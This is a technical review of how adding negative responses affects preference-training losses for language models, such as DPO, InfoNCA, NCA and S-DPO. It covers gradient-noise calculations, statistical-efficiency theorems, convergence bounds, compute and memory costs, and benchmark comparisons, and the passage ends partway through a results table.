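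The pushes also don't determine how the implicit rewards change, because the responses share parameters. The gradient for those parameters is the sum, over the responses, of each response's push times the gradient of its implicit reward. How far a push on B also moves A depends on the model and the text, so it can't be calculated from the four rewards alone.

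## Statistical theory: how much gradient noise extra negatives remove

Extra negatives could make each training step less noisy, and they could also make the final model more accurate by getting more information out of the same prompts. These effects need separate calculations because larger batches or more steps can also compensate for noise, but neither adds information that the dataset lacks.

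### The noise of one training step

The calculation below is our own. We assume that training has just started, that the negatives are independent of one another and of the chosen response, and that the chosen response doesn't depend on K.

Let g₊ be the gradient of the chosen response's implicit reward with respect to the model's parameters, and let g₁, …, g_K−1 be the same for the negatives. At the start, the top-one softmax loss pushes the chosen response up by (K − 1)/K and each negative down by 1/K. A plain gradient step therefore moves the parameters along

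((K − 1)/K) × [g₊ − the average of g₁, …, g_K−1]

DMPO, DPO on pairs of the best response and each other response, and NCA with all its target weight on the chosen response give the same bracketed expression multiplied by a different constant. The constant scales signal and noise equally, so on the first step the gradients of all these losses are equally noisy relative to their size.

The mean of the bracket doesn't depend on K, but its variance does. Let V₊ be the variance of g₊ and V₋ the variance of one negative's gradient, both measured as the average squared distance from the mean. Averaging K − 1 independent negatives divides V₋ by K − 1, so for one prompt

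relative noise is proportional to V₊ + V₋/(K − 1)

If both variances equal V, the noise falls from 2V at K = 2 to 1.33V at K = 4 and 1.07V at K = 16. It cannot fall below V, because each prompt still has only one chosen response, so three negatives (K = 4) already achieve two thirds of the possible reduction.

This is a real gain, but an expensive one. A batch of 256 prompts with four responses each is as noisy as a batch of 384 pairs. The lists contain 1,024 responses and the pairs only 768. To compare batches with the same number of responses, we multiply the noise by K, since a larger K leaves room for fewer prompts:

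| K | Noise, same number of prompts | Noise, same number of responses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00V | 4.00V |
| 4 | 1.33V | 5.33V |
| 8 | 1.14V | 9.14V |
| 16 | 1.07V | 17.1V |

For a fixed amount of compute, gradient variance is proportional to K × [V₊ + V₋/(K − 1)], where K is the number of responses per prompt, and V₊ and V₋ are the gradient variances of the chosen response and of a single negative. This is lowest with √(V₋/V₊) negatives per prompt, which is one when the variances are equal. Lists of four responses give less gradient noise than pairs only if V₋ is more than three times V₊. If more prompts are available, they are therefore usually a better use of compute than more negatives.

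Negatives might be that much noisier if they are longer. *VL Norm* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on mathematics questions, sampled 128 responses to a single question and found that the squared deviation of a response's gradient grew roughly in proportion to its length. Negatives four times as long as the chosen response would then have four times its variance, and the best number of negatives under the formula would be two. But longer responses also take more compute, and accounting for this changes the best number to √(V₋c₊/(V₊c₋)), where c₊ and c₋ are the compute needed to process a chosen response and a negative. If variance and compute both grow in proportion to length, the best number is one again, whatever the lengths.

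### Correlated negatives, best-of-K and scarce prompts

Negatives for the same prompt often resemble each other. If their gradients have correlation ρ with each other but none with the chosen response's gradient, the noise becomes

V₊ + V₋ × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/(K − 1)]

With equal variances and ρ = 0.5, this is 2V at K = 2, 1.67V at K = 4 and 1.53V at K = 16. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a bound with the same structure for a batch of m noisy gradients, where one part shrinks as 1/m and another, due to correlation, does not.

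However, the chosen response may resemble the negatives as closely as they resemble each other, as when all K responses are samples from one model. The shared part then cancels in the subtraction, and the noise is (1 − ρ) times its value for independent responses at every K, so the proportional benefit of extra negatives is unchanged. Correlation therefore reduces that benefit most when the chosen response comes from one source and all the negatives from another, as in the recipe that pairs a 32-billion-parameter model with a 0.6-billion one.

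The assumption that the chosen response doesn't depend on K fails when a developer samples K responses and marks the best as chosen, because a longer list then has a better winner. If quality scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the best response and the average of the others is 1.13 standard deviations at K = 2, 1.37 at K = 4 and 1.88 at K = 16. If the mean gradient difference grows in proportion to this gap while the variances stay the same, the noise for a fixed number of responses, rescaled so that K = 2 still gives 4V, is 3.6V at K = 4, 4.4V at K = 8 and 6.1V at K = 16, so short lists now do slightly better than pairs.

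But most of this benefit comes from having a better chosen response, not from training on more negatives. A developer could sample four responses, then train on only the best and one random other. By the same calculation, the noise would be 2.7V, lower than with all four in the loss. The developer would still have to generate and score four responses, but training would process only two.

The supply of prompts can also be limited. Under the original assumptions, using three negatives instead of one for each of UltraFeedback's 61,000 or so prompts reduces the noise in the full-dataset gradient as much as adding about 30,000 new prompts would. Using the extra negatives also takes much less work than writing new prompts and collecting responses to them.

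### After the first few steps

The early phase of training may be short. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model ranked 98.5% of held-out pairs correctly after 100 steps, 14% of the way through one pass over the data. Most later batches contained only well-separated pairs and contributed almost no gradient.

This makes extra negatives more useful. Suppose that each negative independently has a one-in-ten chance of still being hard, and that DPO on best-against-each gives all the hard negatives the same push and the others none. Suppose also that the variance of one response's gradient is much larger than the squared mean difference. The relative noise is then approximately

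V × [1 + 19/(K − 1)]

or 20V at K = 2, 7.3V at K = 4 and 2.3V at K = 16. For a fixed number of responses, the figures are 40V, 29V and 36V, and the best number of negatives is about four. A pair usually wastes the compute it uses, while a list has a better chance of containing something the model hasn't learned yet. In practice, hard negatives probably cluster on difficult prompts, which would reduce the advantage.

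We found no paper that measures gradient variance against K in a language model. The closest is *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026), which tracks gradient variance while DPO trains GPT-2 to control the sentiment of its text. It uses 20 responses to each of 512 prompts at 20 checkpoints, but compares gradient estimators rather than values of K. Its results suggest that measuring at one checkpoint wouldn't be enough. For one gradient, that of the KL divergence, an improved estimator had 35% of the ordinary estimator's variance at step 50 and 92% at step 938.

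The missing experiment looks quite feasible, since separate gradients for 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts would be enough to compute the noise at every K up to 16 without further training. Until someone does this, the figures above can be trusted only as far as their assumptions.

### The error of the final model

Now suppose training reaches the minimum of the loss on a fixed dataset, so the noise of individual steps no longer matters. The remaining error comes from the finite sample. A method is consistent if this error goes to zero as the dataset grows, and efficient if its error on large datasets is as small as any method's can be. Maximum likelihood, which picks the model that gives the observed data the highest probability, is efficient under standard conditions, so theorists use it as the benchmark.

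Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, prove that their yes-or-no loss is consistent at any fixed ratio of noise samples to data samples. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true distribution and that the noise can produce anything the data can. For models whose probabilities already sum to 1, the loss becomes statistically efficient as the ratio grows without limit, and the choice of noise distribution stops mattering.

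At a finite ratio of noise to data, the choice of noise distribution matters. When the noise has the same distribution as the data, the mean squared error for a normalised model is 1 + 1/(K − 1) times that of maximum likelihood, with K − 1 noise samples per data sample. This factor is 2 at K = 2, 1.33 at K = 4 and 1.07 at K = 16. The figures are the same as for the first training step because the best classifier does no better than chance when noise and data are indistinguishable, and a model at the start of preference training also gives every response the same score. Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommend noise that resembles the data, because the model learns little about the data's structure from noise that is too easy to recognise.

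Their theory covers a single distribution, while a language model has a different distribution for every prompt. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) extends the theory to that case. Its ranking loss, which has the same form as InfoNCE, is consistent even with a single negative. Its binary loss is consistent only if the normalising sum is the same for every prompt, or if the model is flexible enough to make it the same. In the paper's counterexample, two prompts have normalising sums of 4 and 6, and the binary loss estimates the probability of one answer as 30% instead of the true 25%, however many negatives it uses.

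This matters for NCA, which is also a yes-or-no loss. NCA's ideal solution requires the average of e^(implicit reward) over the reference model's responses to equal 1. When β = 1, this always holds because a language model's probabilities sum to 1 for every prompt. When β is below 1, the average is less than 1 unless the trained model is identical to the reference model. At the default β of 0.01, NCA therefore can't reach its theoretical optimum even with unlimited data.

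Ma and Collins also prove that both losses approach the efficiency of maximum likelihood as negatives are added. They assume bounded scores and gradients. For large enough K, the gap in mean squared error is at most C/√(K − 1) for the ranking loss and C/(K − 1) for the binary loss, where the constant C can differ between the two. These are upper bounds with unknown constants, so they don't establish that the binary loss improves faster or that four responses are enough.

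Their language-modelling experiment suggests that gains are small once the number of negatives is already large. Increasing it from 200 to 1,600 lowered the ranking loss's test perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) by about 2 to 3%, depending on the size of the network. But each negative was a single word, so scoring 1,600 of them took little compute. Scoring 1,600 full responses to every prompt would be infeasible.

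Applying these theorems to preference training raises a larger difficulty. The top-one softmax loss is exactly Ma and Collins's ranking loss when β = 1, the negatives come from the reference model, and the chosen response comes separately from some better source. Its target is then the distribution of chosen responses, and as K grows it approaches maximum likelihood, which here is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on those responses. A language model's probabilities are already normalised, so the developer could fine-tune directly, and the theorems give no reason to add negatives instead in this setting.

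The negatives also have to come from the right distribution. S-DPO's implicit rewards divide by the reference model's probabilities, but its recommendation experiments use random titles as negatives instead of sampling them from the reference model. If fine-tuning had already made the reference model perfect and the random titles were drawn uniformly, the policy that minimizes the loss at β = 1 would be proportional to the square of the true distribution. A film twice as likely as another would become four times as likely. Adding negatives would make the estimate of this distorted target more accurate without removing the distortion.

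### Rankings carry more information than winners

Negatives that a judge has compared with the chosen response provide information that fine-tuning cannot. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study this case for reward models in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that judges rank responses according to the Plackett–Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, roughly as if training changed only a network's last layer. They compare the full Plackett–Luce likelihood with InstructGPT's method of splitting each ranking into pairs.

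The full likelihood and the pairwise method are both consistent, and the full likelihood has the smaller error on large datasets. For finite datasets, though, the full likelihood has the weaker guarantee. Its error bound has a factor of K⁴ under the square root, so it grows with K², while the bound for pairs has no such factor. The paper attributes this to a loose proof, and its simulation supports that explanation. With three features, between 10 and 500 rankings, and K = 4 or 9, the full likelihood had the smaller error as the sample grew, and its lead was larger at K = 9.

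These theorems compare two uses of the same list, so they don't measure how much a longer list helps. To measure that, we can calculate the Fisher information, which is the inverse of the squared error on large datasets. We calculated the values in the table ourselves, assuming Plackett–Luce judges, independent responses and nearly equal true rewards, and we set the information in one pair to 1.

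| K | Winner only | All pairs | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 3.60 | 3.83 |
| 9 | 1.78 | 10.8 | 12.3 |

Knowing only the winner of a longer list adds little information, which agrees with the gradient calculation. A full ranking adds much more. At K = 4 it contains nearly four times as much information as a pair for twice the number of responses, so longer lists are better even when prompts are plentiful. Splitting the ranking into pairs loses only 6% of this information at K = 4 and 12% at K = 9, so the choice between the full-ranking and pairwise losses matters little for most datasets. The 36 comparisons among nine InstructGPT responses contain about as much information as 11 independent pairs.

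So, in theory, the order of the negatives is more valuable than their number, and the top-one softmax loss ignores that order. But the calculation assumes that every rank is informative, and a judge who orders the bottom half of a list at random adds no information by ranking it. The calculation also assumes that one set of feature weights fits every prompt, so it leaves out whatever the model would learn about unfamiliar subjects from new prompts.

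### Estimating the normaliser from K responses

Chen, He and colleagues expect a larger K to help InfoNCA by improving its estimate of Z(x), but the estimate is very poor at realistic K. If the ratings divided by α follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of Z(x) from four responses has a typical error of 66%, and reducing the error to 10% requires about 170 responses. With a standard deviation of 2, reaching 10% requires about 5,400 responses.

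InfoNCA doesn't need an accurate estimate of Z(x). An error in Z(x) multiplies all the target weights in a list by the same number, so it changes how much the list counts in training but not where its gradient is zero. Ma and Collins draw a similar contrast between their ranking loss, which is consistent even with one negative, and an older importance-sampling method. The older method estimates the likelihood's gradient from a few weighted samples, and that estimate is biased at any finite K.

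NCA is more sensitive because it uses Z(x) to set the level of each reward. Its gradient with respect to a response's implicit reward is zero when that reward equals log(K × target share). If the chosen response has all the target weight, this value is log K, which is 0.69 for two responses, 1.39 for four and 2.77 for sixteen. Adding negatives therefore increases the implicit reward at which NCA stops pushing the chosen response up, even if the extra negatives contain no useful information.

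### The bias bound for sets of responses

*Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) appears to offer a direct guarantee for longer lists. Its method, MPO, divides the responses to a prompt into a good set and a bad set, and minimizes the negative logarithm of the good set's total softmax share. With one good response, this is the top-one softmax loss. The paper defines "alignment bias" as the difference between the trained model's average on some attribute, such as length, and the average over all acceptable responses. Its theorem states that this bias falls at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of preferred responses per prompt.

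The proof draws n preferred responses independently from the acceptable ones. Their average attribute is typically within σ/√n of the true average, where σ is the attribute's standard deviation. The proof then sets the trained model's average equal to this sample average. It uses neither the MPO loss nor the negatives. The same argument would apply to supervised fine-tuning on n good responses, and it gives no benefit from adding negatives to a single chosen response.

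Even for preferred responses, the bound greatly overstates the problem. It averages the size of the error over prompts, but errors in opposite directions cancel in the overall average. With 60,000 prompts and one preferred response each, the typical error in that average is about 0.4% of σ, while the bound allows a full σ.

### What the softmax assumes about the judge

Most of these results assume that the softmax correctly describes each response's probability of winning. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (Erol, Evren and colleagues, 2026) examines that assumption for InfoNCE. If a judge adds independent random noise to each response's score and picks the highest total, the winning probabilities follow the softmax exactly when the noise has a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. As the list grows, the winner depends more on the largest noise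 values, so the shape of that tail matters more.

The shape of the noise distribution hardly matters for a pair of responses. Suppose one response scores 1 higher than every other. With Gumbel noise, it beats a single rival 73% of the time, and normal noise can be scaled to give the same rate. With that scaling, we calculate that the two distributions give different win rates on longer lists. At K = 4, the better response wins 48% of the time with Gumbel noise and 51% with normal noise, and at K = 16 the figures are 15% and 22%.

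Erol and colleagues find evidence of a mismatch in image models that must match a picture with another view of itself among 510 alternatives. These models score pictures by cosine similarity, which can't exceed 1. For scores near 1, the distance from 1 may predict the winner better than the score itself. Scores of 0.99 and 0.98 differ by 0.01, but the second is twice as far from 1. When they blended the softmax with a rule based on this distance, the best fit gave the rule a weight of 0.33 to 0.50. The blend raised the typical probability of the correct match by 25 to 43% on held-out data.

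Their correction probably doesn't carry over to preference training. An implicit reward has a ceiling, because no probability can exceed 1, but a model would reach it only by producing the same response every time. The general problem does carry over, because K changes where the softmax loss reaches its minimum under the normal-noise judge above, though not under a Plackett–Luce judge. A pairwise loss recovers the true gap of 1, but the top-one softmax loss would settle on 1.14 at K = 4 and 1.47 at K = 16. The error is small for datasets with four responses per prompt but substantial for methods that use fifteen or more negatives.

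## Convergence: what the proofs and the training records show

The amount of noise in a step doesn't determine how long training takes. Training length can be measured by the number of steps a model needs to reach a fixed standard, the number of responses it processes on the way, or the hours it takes on particular hardware. One run can be shorter than another by one of these measures and longer by a different one.

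Suppose pairs reach the standard in 1,000 steps and lists of four reach it in 600, with the same number of prompts in each batch. The lists are 1.7 times as fast per step, but they process 2,400 responses for each prompt in the batch, compared with 2,000 for pairs, or 20% more. Either could take less time overall, because a processor that is half idle when training on pairs can handle extra responses with little added time.

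### A bound on the number of steps

Wu and colleagues prove a limit on the number of steps for their robust Plackett–Luce loss, which mixes the recorded ranking with the least plausible one. The same limit applies to the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss, which is the special case where the least plausible ranking has no weight.

The proof assumes a log-linear model, in which each response has a fixed feature vector ψ(x, y) and a probability proportional to exp(θ · ψ(x, y)), where θ is the parameter vector. The implicit reward is then a weighted sum of the features, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels. Each choice in the ranking adds to the loss the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, minus a linear term. Each of these contributions is convex, and so is their sum, so if the lists are fixed in advance, training can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. Real language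 models change their features as they train, so their losses are not convex.

Under these assumptions, the average of the parameter settings visited in T steps has an expected loss above the minimum of at most

2B · √(4K²B_ψ² + σ²/B_s) / √T

B is the maximum allowed length of θ, B_ψ is the maximum length of a feature vector, σ² is the variance of one prompt's gradient, and B_s is the number of prompts in a mini-batch. Here β = 1.

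Doubling K roughly quadruples the number of steps the bound allows, because the proof adds up the gradients of K choices. The gradient for one choice is the difference between the winner's features and a weighted average of the features still in contention, so its length is at most 2B_ψ, and the length of the sum is at most 2KB_ψ. (The last choice has only one candidate and contributes nothing, so the factor could be K − 1.) The top-one softmax loss has a single choice, so the same argument gives a bound on its gradient's length that doesn't depend on K.

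Dividing the Plackett–Luce loss by K largely removes the penalty without changing where the minimum lies. The next table gives the number of steps guaranteed to meet each of three standards, with B and B_ψ set to 1 and the σ² term omitted. The loss starts at log K! because all K! rankings are equally likely when the implicit rewards are 0.

| Standard for the remaining excess loss | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
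|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss: at most 0.1 | 6,400 | 25,600 | 102,400 |
| Loss divided by K: at most 0.1 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Total loss: at most 10% of its starting value | 13,300 | 2,500 | 910 |

The same theorem can therefore make long lists look slower, equally fast or faster, depending on the standard. Each row gives an upper bound, not a prediction. A run with an upper bound of 102,400 steps could finish in 50, so we can't tell which method is faster by comparing their upper bounds.

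The bound also doesn't capture the benefit of less noisy gradients, which is the main reason to expect a speed-up from extra negatives. Each prompt's gradient has norm at most 2KB_ψ, so the mini-batch average does too. The first term under the square root therefore already covers the noise, and the σ² term is redundant. With no noise, the bound would still be 4KB·B_ψ/√T.

### Curvature, and lists the model writes itself

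A result in an appendix to the same paper seems to favour longer lists. It concerns the curvature of the loss, its matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the gradient grows as the parameters move away from the minimum. In the log-linear model, the curvature from a ranking of K responses is a sum of K − 1 terms, one for each choice, so a pair supplies only one. Each term is the covariance of the features among the responses still available at that choice, weighted by their softmax probabilities.

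At the start of training, if the responses have independent features, the expected curvature from a ranking of four is 3.83 times that from a pair. The Fisher information has the same ratio, because under the Plackett–Luce model it is the average of this curvature. The curvature from a list can also last longer than that from a pair. Midway through the running example, under the same independence assumption, the full ranking has 63% of its original curvature, compared with 94% for the pair A–B and 7% for A–D.

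More curvature does not necessarily make training faster. Multiplying any loss by 3.83 multiplies its curvature by 3.83, but with plain gradient descent, dividing the learning rate by 3.83 then gives the same run. Gradient descent is slow when the loss is much flatter in some directions than in others. A pair adds curvature only along the difference between its two feature vectors, while a ranking of four responses can add it in three directions. That could help if the dataset has few prompts, but over tens of thousands of prompts the pairs probably cover most of the same directions. Wu and colleagues describe the result as one about local geometry and do not claim that their robust loss extracts more information.

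The guarantee is weaker when the current model generates the lists. Changing the parameters then alters both the loss on each list and the probability of drawing that list, and the product of the two need not be convex. Wu and colleagues prove that adding a quadratic term with a large enough coefficient would make it convex, and that the required coefficient grows slightly faster than K². They use this to show that training approaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero, but that point may not be the global minimum.

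The number of steps in this guarantee grows as K⁶, apart from logarithmic factors, so going from two responses to four multiplies it by at least 64. Much of this growth again comes from the scale of the loss, since dividing the loss by K removes four of the six powers. Part of the rest comes from a worst-case step in the proof, which treats the random contributions of K separately sampled responses as if they all pointed the same way. Independent contributions with mean zero partly cancel, so the expected squared length of their sum grows as K, not K². Moving from fixed to self-generated lists does remove convexity, but the same is true for pairs.

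### S-DPO's validation loss

Chen, Tan and colleagues found that S-DPO's validation loss fell faster and further than DPO's on LastFM, a dataset of users' music listening. They conclude that multiple negatives provide "larger and more meaningful gradients", and they credit the extra weight on hard negatives. Of the training records, this is the one researchers could most easily take for proof of faster learning.

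At the start of training, the gradient on the chosen response is larger with three negatives (0.75) than with one (0.5). But the S-DPO and DPO loss curves plot different quantities. With all implicit rewards at 0, the top-one softmax loss used by S-DPO is log K, which is 1.386 for K = 4, while the DPO loss is log 2, or 0.693. Both can fall to zero, so the S-DPO loss has twice as far to fall. The table shows both losses for a model in which the chosen response leads every negative by the same amount.

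| Lead over each negative | DPO loss | Top-one softmax loss, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.744 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.341 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.053 |

When the lead grows from 0 to 1, the DPO loss falls by 0.380 and S-DPO's softmax loss by 0.643. The same improvement therefore looks 1.7 times as large on S-DPO's loss curve. Relative to its starting value, however, the DPO loss falls more, by 55% compared with 46% for S-DPO.

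The initial slope has the same problem. A small step of plain gradient descent lowers the loss in proportion to the squared length of the gradient. If the average direction is the same, S-DPO's loss starts falling (0.75/0.5)² = 2.25 times as fast at the same learning rate. With AdamW, which largely cancels the gradient's scale, the factor would be about 1.5. Hard negatives can't explain this early difference, because every negative has the same weight until the implicit rewards move apart.

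S-DPO may still learn faster, but these curves can't show it. Chen, Tan and colleagues also trained S-DPO and its single-negative variant with the same learning rate (10⁻⁵), batch size (128) and number of passes over the data (three). If each item in the batch is one prompt with its responses, a step at K = 4 processes 512 responses and a step on pairs processes 256, so the single-negative model would have had half the compute. The shared learning rate may also have suited it less well.

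### What a fair comparison would need

A comparison of the two models would need the same measure for both, such as the share of held-out pairs they rank correctly or their win rate against a fixed opponent. Their own losses are unsuitable, partly because the scales differ. Hu and colleagues also found that with too many negatives, DMPO's accuracy dropped while its training loss kept falling.

Each loss should also have its own learning rate for each K, chosen from the same number of trials. The runs should process the same number of responses. To separate the effect of the loss from that of the data, the comparison should include DPO on pairs of the best response with each of the same three negatives, and DPO with one negative redrawn on every pass.

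Learning-rate schedules make it risky to judge convergence speed from a single long run. Chen, Tan and colleagues raise the learning rate from 5% of its maximum and later lower it along a cosine curve. Halfway through such a run, the rate is still high, so the model is usually worse than the final model from a run planned to be half as long. A comparison at several training budgets therefore needs a separate run for each.

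This requires perhaps 50 to 100 training runs, which is feasible with a small model. Wu and colleagues report training times of about one hour per model on eight consumer graphics cards when the responses already exist.

### Compute per step

Chen, Tan and colleagues count the passes through the model. For one chosen response and K − 1 negatives, S-DPO needs K passes, while K − 1 separate pairs need 2(K − 1), because the model processes the chosen response again for each pair. That is 4 passes instead of 6 at K = 4, and 16 instead of 30 at K = 16. The saving approaches one half as K grows. It doesn't depend on the softmax, because at K = 4 a program that processes each response once and then adds up the three DPO losses also needs four passes. InstructGPT's reward model likewise needed only one pass per response.

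S-DPO takes twice as much computation as single-negative DPO with three negatives, and eight times as much with fifteen. Chen, Tan and colleagues tried no more than fifteen, citing limited time and computing resources.

These counts include a separate copy of the prompt for every response, which can considerably overstate the computation that extra negatives require. In S-DPO's task, the responses are only titles and the prompt also lists the candidates, so most of the text is prompt. Suppose the prompt has 400 tokens and each title has 10. Processing the prompt separately for each response takes 820 tokens for a pair and 6,560 for sixteen responses. If the software processes the prompt once and reuses the result for every response, the totals are 420 and 560, so fourteen additional negatives add only a third more tokens. Sharing hardly helps for a chat prompt of 100 tokens with responses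 of 300, where the totals are still 700 and 4,900. Fifteen negatives may therefore be sensible for recommending films but a very poor choice for writing essays.

### Memory

Training software normally keeps the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. Each response's contribution to the gradient depends on the implicit rewards of all the others, so the simplest implementation keeps the intermediate results for all K responses in memory at once.

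Peak memory doesn't have to grow with the number of responses, K. Because the gradient is a push-weighted sum over the responses, a program can run all K responses forward without storing intermediate results, calculate the pushes, and then process the responses one at a time with those pushes held fixed. This gives exactly the same gradient with the peak memory of a single response. Since a backward pass takes about twice the compute of a forward pass, the extra forward pass adds roughly a third to the compute. *GroupDPO* (2026) uses a surrogate loss based on this kind of linearisation and reports much lower peak memory, which allows training on larger groups. Compute therefore limits list length more than memory does.

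Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, go further and skip the full pass for most responses. They fit several Plackett–Luce models at once, one for each group of annotators with different preferences, so k groups and K responses need kK passes. At each step their method picks a few responses at random as anchors. It computes each anchor's implicit reward exactly, along with the gradient of that reward with respect to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the entrance to the network. It then estimates the reward of every other response from a straight-line approximation:

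reward ≈ anchor's reward + gradient · (response's embeddings − anchor's embeddings)

With several anchors, the method averages their estimates. In a test with twelve groups and a 0.6-billion-parameter model, full training with more than 20 responses ran out of memory on a 48 GB card. Using two anchors halved the runtime and cut memory use to a third, with comparable accuracy. With six anchors, the method handled 32 responses and beat the best fully trained version by 4.6%, in less time and with about half the memory.

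The approximation is less accurate than its reported error of "less than 5%" suggests, because that figure is the average squared relative error. The largest value in the main test was 4.8%, which corresponds to a root-mean-square relative error of about 22%. Errors are much smaller for responses whose embeddings are close to an anchor's.

Skipping the full pass also means that the method doesn't compute the full gradient for the list. Li and colleagues do not backpropagate through the estimated rewards, so each step directly raises or lowers only the anchors. The other responses only affect the weights on the anchors' gradients, so the step doesn't directly raise the best response unless it is an anchor. Those weights also need not sum to zero, so whatever the anchors' gradients have in common no longer cancels, which adds noise. On UltraFeedback, ranking accuracy was 75.0% with the approximation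 and 75.6% without it, well within the variation between runs, so the approximation did little visible harm to the final model.

### Generating and rating the responses

All these figures assume that the responses and their ratings already exist. If they don't, preparing them can take far more compute than training. In the LiPO experiments, the judge that compared all the pairs among eight responses had about 14 times as many parameters as the model that wrote them. If compute is proportional to model size and text length, judging the responses to one prompt takes as much as 800 forward passes of the small model on a single response. Training on all eight once takes the equivalent of about 24. Rating each response separately would reduce the judge's work to about 114, which is still nearly five times the compute needed to train on them once.

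Generating responses adds to this, and it is slow for the amount of computation involved because the model has to produce one token after another, while in training it processes all the tokens of a response together. Wu and colleagues report about three hours per model when the current model generates the responses and a 7-billion-parameter reward model ranks them during training, compared with one hour for fixed lists. The two setups may differ in other ways, so the extra two hours only roughly indicate how much time fresh responses add.

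## Experiments with chat and summarisation models, two to eight responses per prompt

To test whether extra negatives lead to better answers, researchers train copies of the same fine-tuned model with different losses or numbers of responses per prompt, then compare the copies' answers. The main experiments on chat and summarisation began in 2024 and used models far weaker than today's, so small differences between losses may not carry over to current models.

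### InfoNCA and NCA with two, three and four responses

Chen, He and colleagues varied K on UltraFeedback, starting from a fine-tuned Mistral-7B. For each prompt, they kept the highest-rated response as the chosen one at every K and added one, two or three of the others as negatives.

GPT-4 judged the results on two benchmarks. MT-bench has 80 two-turn questions and gives a score out of 10, which the table multiplies by 10. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and measures how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to that of a fixed baseline model.

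| K | InfoNCA, MT-bench | NCA, MT-bench | InfoNCA, AlpacaEval | NCA, AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 81.9 |
| 3 | 75.9 | 73.3 | 90.2 | 90.3 | 82.4 |
| 4 | 76.3 | 75.2 | 92.4 | 90.3 | 83.5 |

All four scores are higher at K = 4 than at K = 2, but the AlpacaEval results are weak evidence. InfoNCA's gain of 1.7 points there amounts to 14 of 805 prompts, and each score has a sampling error of about one point. AlpacaEval also left little room for improvement. GPT-4 scored 93.8, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no preference training, scored 92.8. Every model in the sweep scored lower than Mistral-7B-Instruct on AlpacaEval but higher than its 68.4 on MT-bench. The MT-bench gains of 2.5 and 2.0 points are probably more informative, but they come from only 80 questions.

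Under the simplest assumptions in the section on statistical theory, relative gradient noise falls from 2V at K = 2 to 1.5V at K = 3 and 1.33V at K = 4. If the benefit came from less noisy gradients, the second negative should therefore bring three quarters of the total gain. The average score instead rises by 0.5 with the second negative and by 1.1 with the third. These differences are too small to count much against the theory, but they don't support it either.

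The ratings probably explain little of the improvement, because at its default α of 0.01 InfoNCA uses little information beyond which response is best. Chen, He and colleagues also tried values of α up to 3.33, which spread the target much more evenly across responses, and found that MT-bench scores depended less on α than on β. They report that four responses beat two across a range of values for both, so the improvement is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of hyperparameters.

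Every run made one pass over the data, so the models with K = 4 processed twice as many responses as those with K = 2. The sweep therefore supports using extra responses that are already in the dataset, but it doesn't show whether the same compute would be better used on pairs from new prompts.

### DPO on more pairs

If extra negatives help InfoNCA, they might help ordinary DPO too. Chen, He and colleagues tested this by running DPO on the best response paired with each of the other three, and separately on all six possible pairs. The last column of the table gives the percentage of comparisons in which human raters preferred the model to the single-pair DPO baseline.

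| Loss | K | MT-bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval | Human wins against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 2 | 7.34 | 90.6 | – |
| DPO, best against each | 4 | 7.22 | 91.6 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all pairs | 4 | 7.38 | 90.3 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 4 | 7.63 | 92.4 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 4 | 7.52 | 90.3 | 59.4 |

They conclude that combining DPO pairs is inferior to their own losses, InfoNCA and NCA. The results in the table mostly support this for DPO on all six pairs, but not for DPO on the best response paired with each of the others. Human raters liked that second model slightly more than InfoNCA and almost as much as NCA, and its AlpacaEval score is higher than NCA's.

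The human results are also imprecise. The raters used the MT-bench questions and gave a verdict on each of the two turns, which would make 160 verdicts per model. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of wins out of 160 (93, 77, 91 and 95), so NCA is ahead of best-against-each by two verdicts. The standard error of each percentage is about 4 points, and somewhat more if verdicts on the two turns of a question tend to agree. Best-against-each, InfoNCA and NCA look a little better than single-pair DPO, but the differences among the three are too small to rank them.

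Which loss did better depended on the judge. On the same 80 questions, GPT-4 scored best-against-each lower than single-pair DPO, but people preferred best-against-each 58% of the time.

The single-pair DPO baseline may also have had a different training recipe from the others, because the paper's table labels it as Zephyr-7B-β, an existing chat model. InfoNCA at K = 2 is a better baseline because its loss at α = 0.01 is nearly the same as DPO's and it went through the same pipeline as InfoNCA at K = 4. It scored 7.38 and 90.7, close to the Zephyr figures, so the recipe probably made little difference. Chen, He and colleagues describe tuning β for two other baselines but not for the combined-pair versions of DPO, which might have done better with their own β.

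### Eight responses per prompt

Liu and colleagues compared seven losses on lists of eight responses. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and continuing dialogues from an Anthropic dataset. The model being trained, a T5 with 770 million parameters, had written the responses, and a larger ranking model had labelled them.

The table gives the percentage of validation prompts on which a judge preferred the trained model's output to the target text from fine-tuning. The two judges are the ranking model and PaLM 2, a large model from Google.

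| Loss | Reddit, ranking model | Reddit, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, ranking model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax on raw labels | 75.4 | 58.6 | 73.2 | 28.9 |
| DPO, all pairs | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
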